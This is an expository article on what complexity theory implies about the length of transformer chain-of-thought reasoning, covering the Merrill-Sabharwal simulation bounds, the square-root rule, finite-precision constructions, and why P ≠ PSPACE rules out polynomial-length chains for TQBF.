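# What complexity theory implies about the length of chain-of-thought reasoning: P versus PSPACE, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

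## Chains of thought as computation, and the classes of problems used to measure them

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes intermediate text before it gives an answer. The model produces text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and does a limited amount of computation for each one. Once this computation per token is accounted for, a proof that a problem takes a very long time on any computer is also a proof that a model needs a very long chain of thought to solve it.

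Complexity theorists can rarely prove outright that a natural problem is hard. More often, they prove that it is hard if some conjecture is true. One such conjecture is P ≠ PSPACE, roughly the statement that a computer with modest memory and unlimited time can solve problems that no fast algorithm can. Most specialists believe it, but it remains open. For years, the strongest limits on chain length depended on another conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026.

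### From one token to a chain

The language models are decoder-only transformers, which are neural networks built as a stack of layers. A transformer turns each token of the input into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates these lists using attention (a weighted average over other positions in the text) and a small calculation at each position separately. In a decoder, each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. The last layer's numbers at the last position determine one new token. As Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, the decoder appends that token to the text and runs again on the longer text. It repeats this for a set number of rounds.

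Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, wrote the loop down as a formula. Let f be the function from a text to its next token that a given transformer computes, and let the dot stand for joining two strings. Then

f^0(x) = x,  f^(k+1)(x) = f^k(x) · f(f^k(x)).

The chain of thought is the sequence of tokens the model generates between reading its input and giving its answer. Generating one token is a decoding step. On an input of n tokens, the model may take t(n) decoding steps, and the last token is its answer, where 1 means yes and any other token means no. CoT(t(n)) is the class of yes-or-no problems that some fixed transformer decides in O(t(n)) steps, meaning at most a constant multiple of t(n) once n is large. These definitions follow *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026), which treats the number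 of steps as a resource like time and memory.

Because f is defined as a function, the same text always leads to the same next token. But deployed models usually sample the next token from a probability distribution. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even then, the pass through the layers is deterministic and only the choice of token is random.

A single decoding step can do a lot of work in parallel but very little in sequence. Within a layer, the model can update all positions at the same time, each from the output of the layer below. A longer input adds positions and lengthens the sums, but it doesn't add layers. A model with 80 layers processes a prompt of 100 tokens and a prompt of 100,000 tokens in the same 80 stages. If a task consists of 10,000 operations that each need the result of the one before, and there is no shortcut, 80 stages are too few. Le and colleagues give this as the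 intuitive reason constant-depth transformers fail at tasks that require many sequential steps. A chain of thought gets around the limit because each new token is an input to the next run of the model, so a chain of t tokens takes t runs in sequence.

*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a chain of thought as a set of scratchpad tokens that the model discards before the final answer. It cites a result by Li and colleagues that such tokens let a transformer of constant depth solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise require proportionally many layers.

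Merrill and Sabharwal's simplest construction is a transformer that simulates a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads a string once, symbol by symbol, and changes state according to a table. The transformer writes the automaton's current state as a token. At the next step, attention retrieves the next input symbol, and the network looks up the new state in the table and writes it as another token. For an input of length n, the transformer produces the answer after n + 1 decoding steps. Each step is simple because the tokens carry the state forward. If a standard conjecture about small circuits is true, a transformer that answers without a chain of thought cannot do this for every automaton.

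The model computes the answer in one more pass, which is as shallow as the others. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) concludes from this that all the multi-step work happens in the chain, and that once the chain ends, a shallow circuit could compute the answer from the input and the finished text. Models can also take sequential steps without writing tokens. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares written chains with "latent thought", for example in looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly. Counting tokens misses this work, so limits on chain length do not carry over to such models without a separate argument.

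The same model, with fixed layers and weights, must handle inputs of every length, just as one automaton handles strings of any length. This is an idealisation, since real models have a maximum context length (Kolaitis and Sengupta mention 256,000 tokens as an example). In Merrill and Sabharwal's model, the precision of the numbers inside the network may still grow slowly with the length of the text, in proportion to log(n + t(n)) bits, which is just enough to represent positions in the text.

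### Growth, worst cases and yes-or-no questions

The input length n is the number of symbols needed to write the input. For a problem about numbers, this is the number of digits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that a binary numeral of 60 digits denotes a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. A method that counts up to the number it receives is therefore far too slow, even though the input fits on one line.

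A function of n is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3. Exponential functions, such as 2^n, have n in the exponent. A function is superpolynomial if no polynomial bounds it. Examples include 2^n and 2^√n, which grows much more slowly.

| Number of steps | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^2 | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| n^3 | 1,000 | 125,000 | 1,000,000 |
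| 2^√n | about 9 | about 134 | 1,024 |
| 2^n | 1,024 | about 1.1 × 10^15 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

A model that writes 100 tokens a second would take under three hours to write n^3 tokens when n = 100, but roughly 357,000 years to write 2^n tokens when n = 50.

In the table, 2^√n is smaller than n^2 at n = 50 and n = 100, and overtakes it only beyond n = 256. Growth rates describe what happens once n is large enough, which may be larger than any size of practical interest. Aaronson (2017), in *P=?NP*, a survey of the field, acknowledges this with a more extreme pair: for any practical n, 1.0000001^n steps are preferable to n^1000. Drawing the line at polynomials is still defensible, partly because such running times are rare, and most problems of interest that have polynomial algorithms have linear, quadratic or cubic ones. Polynomials also form the smallest class of functions that contains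 the linear ones and is closed under addition, multiplication and composition, so a fast procedure that calls another fast procedure is still fast, and the details of the machine stop mattering.

An algorithm's running time can vary widely between inputs of the same length. Complexity theory usually works with the worst case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the maximum number of steps over all inputs of size n. An algorithm that is fast on 999 of every 1,000 inputs but takes exponential time on the other has an exponential worst-case time. A worst-case lower bound therefore shows that hard inputs exist, but not how common they are.

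A decision problem is a question with a yes-or-no answer for each input, such as "Is this number prime?", or equivalently the set of inputs for which the answer is yes. "What is the best timetable?" is not a decision problem. However, when solutions to a search problem are easy to check, a fast method for answering yes-or-no questions can also be used to find one. Aaronson gives the standard argument. We first ask whether there is a solution whose first bit is 0. If there is, we set that bit to 0, and otherwise to 1. We then ask the same question about the second bit, keeping the first bit fixed, and so on. This gives a full solution after as many questions as the solution has bits.

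### 3-SAT, certificates and reductions

The standard hard problem of this kind is satisfiability. Its input is a formula in variables that can be true or false, such as

(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z),

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Each bracket is a clause, and each entry in it, a variable or its negation, is a literal. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding, for a formula whose clauses have at most three literals each, whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. Here the answer is yes: x and y true, z false will do. Each of the three clauses rules out exactly one of the eight possible assignments, which leaves five that work. Aaronson gives a formula for which the answer is no. Its six clauses together require that at least one of x, y and z is true, that at least one is false, and that all three are equal.

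With n variables there are 2^n assignments, so trying them all takes exponential time, but checking a single one is quick. This difference motivates the classes P and NP. P is the class of decision problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in the input length. NP is the class of decision problems whose yes-answers have certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment. NP doesn't require certificates for no-answers, and nobody knows of a type of proof that is short and easy to check for every unsatisfiable formula. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem unaided can ignore the certificate.

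Complexity theorists compare problems using reductions. A polynomial-time reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any input of X into an input of Y with the same answer. A fast algorithm for Y then gives a fast algorithm for X, which translates its input into an input of Y and then solves that.

The reduction from circuits to 3-SAT is a good example. Suppose the question is whether some setting of the input wires makes a logic circuit output 1. Introduce a variable for every wire, and for every gate add clauses that force its output to be correct. For an "and" gate with inputs a and b and output c, the clauses are

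(a ∨ ¬c) ∧ (b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c).

If c is true, the first two clauses force a and b to be true, and if a and b are both true, the last one forces c to be true. One further clause requires the circuit's final output to be 1. The formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when the circuit has a suitable input, and it is only a constant factor larger than the circuit.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Cook and Levin proved in the early 1970s that satisfiability is NP-complete, essentially because a circuit can simulate any program that checks certificates. Thousands of other problems have since been proved NP-complete, including the travelling salesperson problem and graph colouring. Either all of them have polynomial algorithms or none does, and P ≠ NP is the conjecture that none does. Reductions between these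 problems may lengthen the input, say from n to n^2. This doesn't affect whether a problem has a polynomial algorithm, but it makes statements about the exponent in the running time less precise.

### TQBF, polynomial memory and exponential time

In 3-SAT the question is whether suitable values exist. One can also mix "there exists" (∃) with "for all" (∀), as in

∀x ∃y ((x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y)).

The formula means that for every x there is a y such that exactly one of x and y is true. This is true, since y can always be the opposite of x. Swapping the quantifiers to ∃y ∀x makes the formula false, because no single y differs from both values of x. TQBF, short for "true quantified Boolean formula", is the problem of deciding whether such a formula, with a quantifier for every variable, is true. Satisfiability is the special case in which all the quantifiers are ∃.

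Such a formula can be seen as a game. One player picks the values of the ∃ variables and tries to make the formula true, the opponent picks the values of the ∀ variables and tries to make it false, and they move in the order of the quantifiers. The formula is true exactly when the first player has a winning strategy. This is also why a certificate is hard to give. Aaronson remarks that a proof that White wins at chess would have to include a reply to every possible line of play by Black.

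A simple procedure decides whether a quantified formula is true. It sets the first variable to true and evaluates the rest, does the same with the variable set to false, and combines the two results according to the quantifier. Repeating this for every variable takes about 2^n evaluations for n variables. The procedure needs little memory, because it stores only the current values and a partial result for each variable, and it can reuse the space for the second attempt. PSPACE is the class of decision problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input length, however long it takes. TQBF is PSPACE-complete, as are many board games when generalised to an n × n board with a polynomial limit on the number of moves.

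EXPTIME, which Aaronson writes as EXP, is the class of decision problems that a computer can solve in time 2^(p(n)) for some polynomial p. The four classes form a chain:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME.

The symbol ⊆ allows the two classes to be equal. NP lies inside PSPACE because a computer can try all certificates one after another, reusing the same memory. PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME because a machine whose complete state fits into p(n) bits has at most 2^(p(n)) different states, so after that many steps it has either stopped or entered an infinite loop.

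Among P, NP, PSPACE and EXPTIME, only P and EXPTIME have been proved to differ. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns published in 1965 and which states that computers with sufficiently more time can solve strictly more problems. The proof constructs a problem that every faster program gets wrong on some input, by simulating each such program on a chosen input and reversing its output. Since P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME, at least one of these three inclusions must be strict, but nobody has proved which. P might still equal PSPACE, in which case TQBF could be solved in polynomial time. A proof of P ≠ NP would rule this out, but P ≠ PSPACE could hold even if P = NP.

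### Conditional lower bounds

An upper bound on a problem's difficulty is comparatively easy to establish because one algorithm is enough, whereas a lower bound has to cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Because separations such as P ≠ PSPACE remain unproven, complexity theorists mostly settle for conditional lower bounds, which are proofs that a problem needs a certain amount of time, or a model a certain chain length, if a named conjecture is true. These proofs usually show that beating the bound would make the conjecture false. For example, every problem in PSPACE reduces to TQBF, so a polynomial-time algorithm for TQBF would give one for every problem in PSPACE, and P would equal PSPACE. Hence, if P ≠ PSPACE, TQBF has no polynomial-time algorithm.

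Papers often state the condition with the word "unless". For example, Merrill and Sabharwal show that transformers with a linear number of decoding steps cannot recognise all context-free languages (the sets of strings that a certain simple type of grammar generates) unless some algorithm can do so in roughly quadratic time. The best algorithms they cite are slower, but no one has proved that a quadratic one is impossible. If one is found, the implication will still be a correct theorem, but it will no longer establish the bound. The limits that depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis lost their support in this way in October 2026.

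These classes apply to language models because, as Merrill and Sabharwal proved, transformers with chains of polynomial length decide exactly the problems in P. The same model must handle inputs of every length, since for any single length a large enough network could store every answer in a table and work without a chain. The question is how fast the chain length t(n) must grow with n for a single transformer, with fixed layers and weights, to solve a hard problem such as 3-SAT or TQBF correctly on every input.

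## How a number of tokens converts into computing time

Merrill and Sabharwal proved an exchange rate between decoding steps and the steps of an ordinary computer that covers both directions:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(n^2 + t(n)^2).

The formula leaves out logarithmic factors on the right-hand side. TIME(t(n)) is the class of decision problems that a multitape Turing machine solves in O(t(n)) steps. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a fixed set of states and a few tapes divided into cells, with a head on each tape. In one step, it reads the symbols under its heads and, following a fixed table, writes new symbols there, moves each head by one cell and enters a new state.

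The left inclusion means that if a machine solves a problem in t steps, some transformer solves it with a chain of about t tokens. The right inclusion means that a machine can reproduce a chain of t tokens in about n^2 + t^2 steps. Proofs that a hard problem needs a long chain use only the right inclusion, since it turns a short chain into a fast algorithm.

### Simulating a transformer on a Turing machine

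Attention accounts for most of the work that grows with the length of the text. Each layer has several attention heads that run side by side. For every position, a head computes three short lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current position's query with each earlier position's key to get a score, then averages the values, giving more weight to positions with higher scores.

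Merrill and Sabharwal sketch a Turing machine that does the same with one work tape for keys and another for values. For each new position, the machine

1. computes the query, key and value, and appends the key and the value to their tapes;
2. runs through both tapes from the start, and for each position computes the score, multiplies it with the value and adds the result to a running sum;
3. divides by the total of the scores and carries out the rest of the layer.

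After the last layer, the machine has the next token, which it then processes as the newest position. It never has to recompute an old key or value, because no position in a decoder depends on later positions.

For each of the n + t positions, the machine runs through at most n + t key-value pairs. The total is therefore at most (n + t)^2 pairs, which is at most 2(n^2 + t^2). The numbers of heads and layers don't depend on n or t, so they only multiply this total by a constant.

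The numbers in the network have O(log(n + t)) bits. Adding two p-bit numbers takes time proportional to p, and multiplying them by the school method takes time proportional to p^2. The arithmetic for one pair therefore takes O(log^2(n + t)) steps, which is where the logarithmic factors come from.

An input of n = 1,000 tokens and a chain of t = 10,000 give 11,000 positions, so the bound allows for 11,000^2 = 121 million pairs. In a decoder, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, which cuts the number to 11,000 × 11,001 / 2, or about 60.5 million. Only about half a million of these pairs are within the input. A position up to 11,000 takes 14 bits to write, and multiplying two 14-bit numbers takes about 14^2 = 196 bit operations, so one multiplication per pair takes about 12 billion bit operations for each head in each layer. If the chain doubles to 20,000 tokens, the number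 of pairs rises to about 220 million, or 3.6 times as many. For very long chains, this factor approaches four.

### Writing out a Turing machine's run as a chain of thought

The left inclusion requires a transformer to imitate a Turing machine. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer writes one token per step, which records the machine's new state, the symbols it has just written and the directions in which its heads moved. There are finitely many such combinations, so a fixed vocabulary is enough. Writing out the full tape after every step could need about t^2 tokens, because a machine that runs for t steps may use t cells.

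The text doesn't contain the tape, so the model has to work out the symbol under the head from the record of changes. In Kolaitis and Sengupta's outline, the model adds up all earlier head movements to get the current position, finds the most recent step when the head was there, and reads off the symbol the machine wrote. A small network then uses the machine's table to produce the next token.

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use the example of a one-tape machine that replaces "ab" with "cb". One way to build such a machine is to let it move right and remember in its state whether it has just seen an a. If it then meets a b, it goes back one cell and changes the a to a c. On the input aab, its first four steps are:

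| Step | State | Head at cell | Symbol read | Token: new state, symbol written, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 1 | a, from the input | seen-a, a, right |
| 2 | seen-a | 2 | a, from the input | seen-a, a, right |
| 3 | seen-a | 3 | b, from the input | go-back, b, left |
| 4 | go-back | 2 | a, from token 2 | resume, c, right |

Before step 4, the head has moved right twice and left once, so it is one cell to the right of where it started, at cell 2. The latest token written there is token 2, and it contains an a. If the head returned to cell 2 after step 4, both token 2 and token 4 would match, and the model would have to take token 4 to get the correct symbol, c. (In Merrill and Sabharwal's version, the input has a read-only tape of its own, and a separate attention head reads it.)

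Since every machine step takes one token, t machine steps take t decoding steps, plus one more for the yes-or-no answer.

### The layer-norm hash

The difficult part is finding the earlier visits to the same cell. Attention computes averages, so at position i of the text the model gets the sum of the head movements divided by i. Cell 2 becomes 2/6 at position 6 and 2/9 at position 9, so the model can't match the two visits by comparing these numbers directly.

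Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with what they call the layer-norm hash. The model can also compute 1/i, by averaging a marker that is 1 at the first token and 0 everywhere else. The pairs (2/6, 1/6) and (2/9, 1/9) are arrows of different lengths that point in the same direction, the direction of (2, 1). Transformers already contain an operation that removes differences in length: layer normalisation, which shifts a list of numbers so that its mean is zero and then rescales it to a standard length. To stop the shift from distorting the pair, the construction adds the negatives of both numbers, so that the mean is zero from the start:

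φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y).

As a result, each cell number has its own direction, which is the same wherever in the text the model computes it. The score for a query about cell q and a key for cell k is

(qk + 1) / √((q^2 + 1)(k^2 + 1)),

which equals 1 if q = k and is smaller otherwise. For cell 2, the score is 1 with cell 2 itself, about 0.990 with cell 3 and about 0.949 with cell 1. A head that attends only to the highest score will therefore retrieve a token written at cell 2.

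When several tokens match, attention must select the most recent one, so the construction adds a small bonus to the scores of later tokens. This bonus is smaller than the gap between the scores of neighbouring cells, so it can only break ties. If the tape head has never visited the cell, attention returns a mixture of other cells' directions. The network can detect that this mixture differs from the direction it queried, and it then treats the cell as blank.

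The gaps between scores become very small as the cell numbers grow. Cell 100 scores 1 with itself and about 1 − 5 × 10^-9 with cell 99. The gap near cell N is about 1/(2N^4), and resolving it takes roughly 4 log2(N) bits. The theoretical model allows this logarithmic growth in precision, but the 16-bit numbers in deployed models are far less precise than this requires.

### Polynomial chains decide exactly P

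If the chain length is polynomial, say t(n) = n^k, then by the right inclusion a Turing machine can do the same work in about n^2 + n^(2k) steps. That is also polynomial, so the problem is in P. Conversely, a Turing machine can solve any problem in P in n^k steps for some k, and by the left inclusion a transformer can simulate that machine with about n^k tokens. Transformers with chains of polynomial length therefore decide exactly the problems in P.

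The result covers problems such as solving systems of linear equations, which transformers without a chain of thought cannot solve for all input sizes if a standard conjecture holds. However, Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times, as such chains require, is often intractable in practice.

The exponent also depends on the type of machine. Real computers have random access, so they can fetch any memory cell in one step, while a Turing machine has to move its head there. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) points out that one such access may force a Turing machine to scan a stretch of tape as long as the computation so far. Depth-first search, which can decide whether a path connects two points in a network, takes linear time with random access and quadratic time without it. A transformer that simulates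 a Turing machine would therefore need about n^2 tokens for this search. The paper also shows how to avoid this scanning in models whose reasoning steps are lists of real numbers instead of tokens. These models need about as many steps as the random-access program, multiplied by the time a single instruction takes.

This difference doesn't affect lower bounds on length. A random-access computer can simulate a Turing machine without a significant slowdown, so a problem that needs time T with random access also needs about that much on a Turing machine.

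### The square-root rule

Suppose a problem needs time T(n), and a transformer solves it with a chain of t(n) tokens. Simulating the transformer solves the problem in about n^2 + t^2 steps, so this total cannot be less than T. If T is well above n^2, the t^2 term must account for most of the steps, so t must be at least √T, up to logarithmic factors. If T is n^2 or less, the argument gives no useful lower bound on t, because the simulation already spends n^2 steps on reading the input.

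Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, use a cruder conversion. They assume that each run of the model takes time O(n^2), and conclude that a problem that needs time T needs at least about T/n^2 tokens. The two formulas can give very different results:

| Time the problem needs | √T | T/n^2 |
|---|---|---|
| n^3 | n^1.5 | n |
| n^4 | n^2 | n^2 |
| n^6 | n^3 | n^4 |
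| 2^n | 2^(n/2) | 2^n / n^2 |

The assumption of O(n^2) time per run ignores two things, with opposite effects on the estimate. First, the model can reuse stored keys and values, so a new token requires only one pass over the text so far. Ignoring this overestimates the computing time for short chains. For n = 1,000 and t = 10,000, the assumption gives 10,000 × 1,000^2 = 10 billion pairs of tokens, when the actual number is about 60 million. Second, the text grows with the chain, so the assumption underestimates the computing time for very long chains.

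The two errors cancel when the chain has about n^2 tokens, which corresponds to T = n^4. For easier problems, T/n^2 is a correct but weaker bound than √T, and for harder problems it is higher than the simulation can justify. If T = 2^n and n = 100, the T/n^2 formula gives a minimum of about 10^26 tokens, but the proof only establishes a minimum of about 10^15. Tomlinson and colleagues also conclude that NP-hard problems (those to which every problem in NP reduces) have no chains of polynomial length unless P = NP. This conclusion holds under either formula, since both convert superpolynomial time into superpolynomial length.

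The square-root rule may underestimate the number of tokens needed. If the fastest algorithm for a problem takes time T on a Turing machine, the two inclusions show only that the shortest chain has between about √T and T tokens. Le and colleagues leave open whether a machine can simulate a chain of t tokens in close to t steps. If it can, the shortest chain would have close to T tokens.

The quadratic cost may not be final. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) gives an algorithm that approximates attention over n positions in about n^(2−1/d) time, where d is the length of each query and key. For d = 128, however, the exponent is still 1.992. The algorithm also takes all queries at once, whereas in a chain of thought each query depends on tokens the model must generate first. The result therefore doesn't directly improve the rule.

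### Which direction needs which assumption

The two inclusions rest on different assumptions about the transformer.

| Assumption | Bounding a chain's power by computing time | Imitating a Turing machine with a chain |
|---|---|---|
| The same layers and weights for all input lengths | needed | the construction satisfies it |
| Numbers with O(log(n + t)) bits | needed as a maximum | needed as a minimum |
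| Saturated attention | not needed | needed |
| No position attends to itself | not needed | needed |
| Projected pre-norm | not needed | needed |

Fixed weights matter for the simulation because the Turing machine has to contain them in its finite program. The machine also has to reproduce the numbers that represent each token's position in the text, so Merrill and Sabharwal require that these numbers can be computed quickly. Brösamle and Eckstein describe an earlier construction, by Li and colleagues, in which the position numbers encode an entire logic circuit.

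More bits of precision make the arithmetic slower, so the simulation needs an upper limit on them. But the construction that imitates a machine needs enough bits to tell neighbouring cells apart.

The remaining three assumptions serve only that construction. Saturated attention splits all the weight equally among the positions with the highest score, whereas the softmax attention in deployed models gives every position some weight. Le and colleagues argue that saturated attention is a reasonable approximation because trained models often concentrate their attention on a few positions. The rule that no position attends to itself prevents the search for an earlier visit to a cell from returning the current position. Projected pre-norm lets a layer select part of a list of numbers before normalising it, which the layer-norm hash requires. Standard transformers normalise the whole list.

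If real transformers don't work like this, a chain of t tokens may not be *enough*. That wouldn't weaken the square-root rule, because Merrill and Sabharwal's right inclusion also holds without these three assumptions.

### Chains of exponential length

Merrill and Sabharwal state their simulation of Turing machines for at most polynomial running times. The known algorithms for problems such as 3-SAT and TQBF take exponential time in the worst case, so it matters whether the simulation also works for longer running times.

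The polynomial limit on chain length doesn't seem to be necessary. The proof doesn't use it anywhere else, and the steps that could fail for long chains depend only on precision. Merrill and Sabharwal define precision as a constant times log(n + t(n)), so it grows with the chain. The gap between neighbouring cells shrinks as 1/(2N^4), and a large enough constant gives enough precision to distinguish them even if N is exponential in n. Le and colleagues restate both inclusions without the polynomial limit. Their own theorem requires the ratio of log t(n + 1) to log t(n) to approach 1, which it does for t(n) = 2^n.

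When t = 2^n, the length of the numbers in the network becomes proportional to n. At 4 bits for every doubling of the text, an input of 100 tokens needs around 400 bits. The logarithmic factors in the simulation also become powers of n, since they are powers of log t. If a problem needs time 2^n, this reduces the guaranteed chain length from 2^(n/2) to about 2^(n/2)/n, which is still exponential. One technical condition is that a machine must be able to compute t(n) within the time allowed, so that it can stop on time. The usual polynomials and exponentials all satisfy this condition.

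### Softmax attention with 16-bit numbers

Work from late 2025 and 2026 brings the imitation of Turing machines closer to the transformers that companies deploy. Brösamle and Eckstein calculated where rounding breaks the layer-norm hash. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a search for cell 7 returns cell 6. The first error they report is at cell 8 in the other standard 16-bit format, at cell 61 with 32 bits, and at cell 7,875 with 64 bits. A deployed model could not use this hash for any computation of interesting length.

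The alternative construction writes positions in binary and spreads the digits over many entries of the list of numbers, where each entry only has to be −1, 0 or 1. Softmax attention can tell such lists apart even after rounding. The number of tokens is still proportional to the number of machine steps, but finding the latest visit to a cell now takes a binary search, which needs further layers for each bit of the position. The model's depth and width have to grow with the logarithm of the longest run it should handle, so the construction no longer gives one fixed transformer for all inputs.

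The required model sizes are realistic. Brösamle and Eckstein find that their construction lets a model with GPT-3's dimensions (96 layers) simulate a small Turing machine for about half a billion steps if the model computes attention weights exactly. If it rounds the attention weights too, the guaranteed number of steps falls to about 8,000, mainly because the construction then needs twice as many layers for the same length.

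They also tested whether size or precision matters more in training. Small transformers learned to imitate a search algorithm for Sudoku puzzles, with chains of up to 16,384 tokens. At the longest chains, a 6-layer model failed well short of the lengths in its training data. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, but an 8-layer model did well. This is what we would expect from the new construction, though it is only one task, and longer training also helped the smaller model somewhat.

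Other constructions keep the model fixed but need more tokens. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that softmax transformers with a chain of thought can carry out any computation. According to Brösamle and Eckstein, however, simulating t machine steps this way may take a number of tokens exponential in t. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, use hard attention and fix both the size of the model and the number of bits. In their construction, each machine step takes s^c tokens, where s is the number of tape cells the machine uses and c is a constant that shrinks as the model gets more heads and layers. For a two-tape machine and a model in which heads times layers equals 6,000, s^c is at most 2 for any s up to 2^500.

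| Construction | Attention | Model size | Bits per number | Tokens for t machine steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | saturated | fixed | about log t | about t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | softmax | grows with log t | about log log t | about t |
| Li and Wang | hard | fixed | fixed | about t × s^c |
| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | fixed | about t | exponential in t |

None of this shortens the chains that hard problems require. Fixed softmax models with 16-bit numbers fall under the right inclusion. For Brösamle and Eckstein's growing models, the work of simulating each token increases only by logarithmic factors, as long as the machine can compute the weights itself.

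In Li and Wang's construction, each token attends only to a few earlier tokens at fixed distances, so producing it takes constant time however long the text is. If all transformers worked this way, producing t tokens would take about t steps on a random-access computer, and a problem that needs T steps on that computer would need a chain of about T tokens. The square-root rule allows for much shorter chains because full attention lets each new token draw on the entire text before it.

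## Why P ≠ PSPACE rules out polynomial-length chains for PSPACE-complete problems

An ordinary computer can reproduce a chain of thought of polynomial length in polynomial time. For TQBF, the problem of deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, this leads to a short argument:

1. If a fixed transformer decides a problem with a polynomial number of decoding steps, the problem is in P.
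2. Every problem in PSPACE reduces to TQBF in polynomial time.
3. So if a fixed transformer decided TQBF with a polynomial number of decoding steps, every problem in PSPACE would be in P, and P would equal PSPACE.
4. P ≠ PSPACE.
5. Therefore, no fixed transformer decides TQBF with a polynomial number of decoding steps.

P ≠ PSPACE is the only conjecture in the list. The same argument works for every other PSPACE-complete problem.

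### What the steps rely on

Converting chains into algorithms means applying Merrill and Sabharwal's right inclusion to polynomial t(n). This doesn't depend on idealised attention, but the layers and weights must be the same for every input length.

The requirement of fixed weights is easy to overlook. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, state as a known fact that problems outside polynomial time cannot have chains of polynomial length, and credit Merrill and Sabharwal. That is correct for Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers. But Amiri and colleagues prove their own bounds for a more permissive model, which allows a different transformer for each input length, a vocabulary that grows with the input, and arbitrary functions inside the layers. In that model, about n tokens are enough to decide any problem at all.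 The i-th token can stand for the first i symbols of the input, and once a single token stands for the whole input, the network can look up the answer in a table. (Their own bounds, for tasks such as deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s, hold even for this model.)

The reduction to TQBF must run in polynomial time, as Minea (2019) stresses in *PSPACE-Completeness. Games*. A reduction limited only to polynomial memory could solve the original problem itself and then output an obviously true or false formula. A fast algorithm for TQBF would then not imply a fast algorithm for the original problem.

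Combining the steps makes the exponents grow quickly. For a machine that uses n^2 bits of memory on inputs of length n, the standard reduction produces a formula of length about n^4. If a transformer could decide formulas of length N with N^3 tokens, it would need n^12 tokens for this formula, and simulating the transformer would take about n^24 steps. This algorithm would be impractical, but it would run in polynomial time, which is enough to contradict P ≠ PSPACE.

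The argument requires every problem in PSPACE to reduce to TQBF, but it doesn't require TQBF itself to be in PSPACE. The conclusion therefore applies to every PSPACE-hard problem, meaning any problem that everything in PSPACE reduces to, including some that are harder than anything in PSPACE.

### Why every PSPACE problem reduces to TQBF

Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved in the 1970s that TQBF is PSPACE-complete, using a technique from Walter Savitch's earlier theorem about memory. Fortnow's *Beyond NP* (2005) recounts this history, and Bun's lecture notes, *Savitch's Theorem, PSPACE, PSPACE-Completeness* (2023), give the full proof.

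Let M be a polynomial-space machine that decides a problem in PSPACE. A configuration of M consists of its state, the positions of its heads and the contents of its tapes. It fits into m bits, where m is polynomial in the input length, so M has at most 2^m configurations. We can assume that M clears its tapes before it accepts, so that there is only one accepting configuration. M then accepts its input exactly when a path of machine steps leads from the starting configuration to the accepting one. This path has at most 2^m steps, because a longer one would repeat a configuration and M would loop forever.

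The reduction has to express "such a path exists" as a short formula. This is easy for problems in NP because the machine that checks a certificate stops after polynomially many steps, and a formula can describe every one of them. A PSPACE machine may run for 2^m steps, too many for a short formula to list individually.

The solution is to halve the path repeatedly. Let Ψ_i(C, C′) be a formula that is true exactly when M can get from configuration C to configuration C′ in at most 2^i steps. For i = 0, the formula only has to check whether C and C′ are equal or one step apart, and a short list of clauses can do that. For larger i, the path must have a midpoint v, which suggests

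Ψ_i(C, C′) = ∃v (Ψ_(i−1)(C, v) ∧ Ψ_(i−1)(v, C′)).

This is correct, but each formula contains two copies of the one before, so its length doubles with every halving. With m = 20, the final formula would contain 2^20, or about a million, copies of Ψ_0.

A "for all" quantifier lets both halves share a single copy:

Ψ_i(C, C′) = ∃v ∀x ∀y (((x = C ∧ y = v) ∨ (x = v ∧ y = C′)) → Ψ_(i−1)(x, y)).

The arrow means "if ... then". Here x and y range over all pairs of configurations, but the formula constrains only the pairs (C, v) and (v, C′), which are the two halves of the path. Each halving now adds a number of symbols proportional to m, so after m halvings the formula is about m^2 symbols long, which is polynomial. With m = 20, it contains one copy of Ψ_0 inside 20 layers of quantifiers.

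Bun also describes the construction as a game. One player claims that M accepts and names the configuration halfway along the path. The opponent chooses which half to dispute, the first player names the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, a dispute about a million machine steps is reduced to a single step, which is easy to check. The first player has a winning strategy exactly when M accepts.

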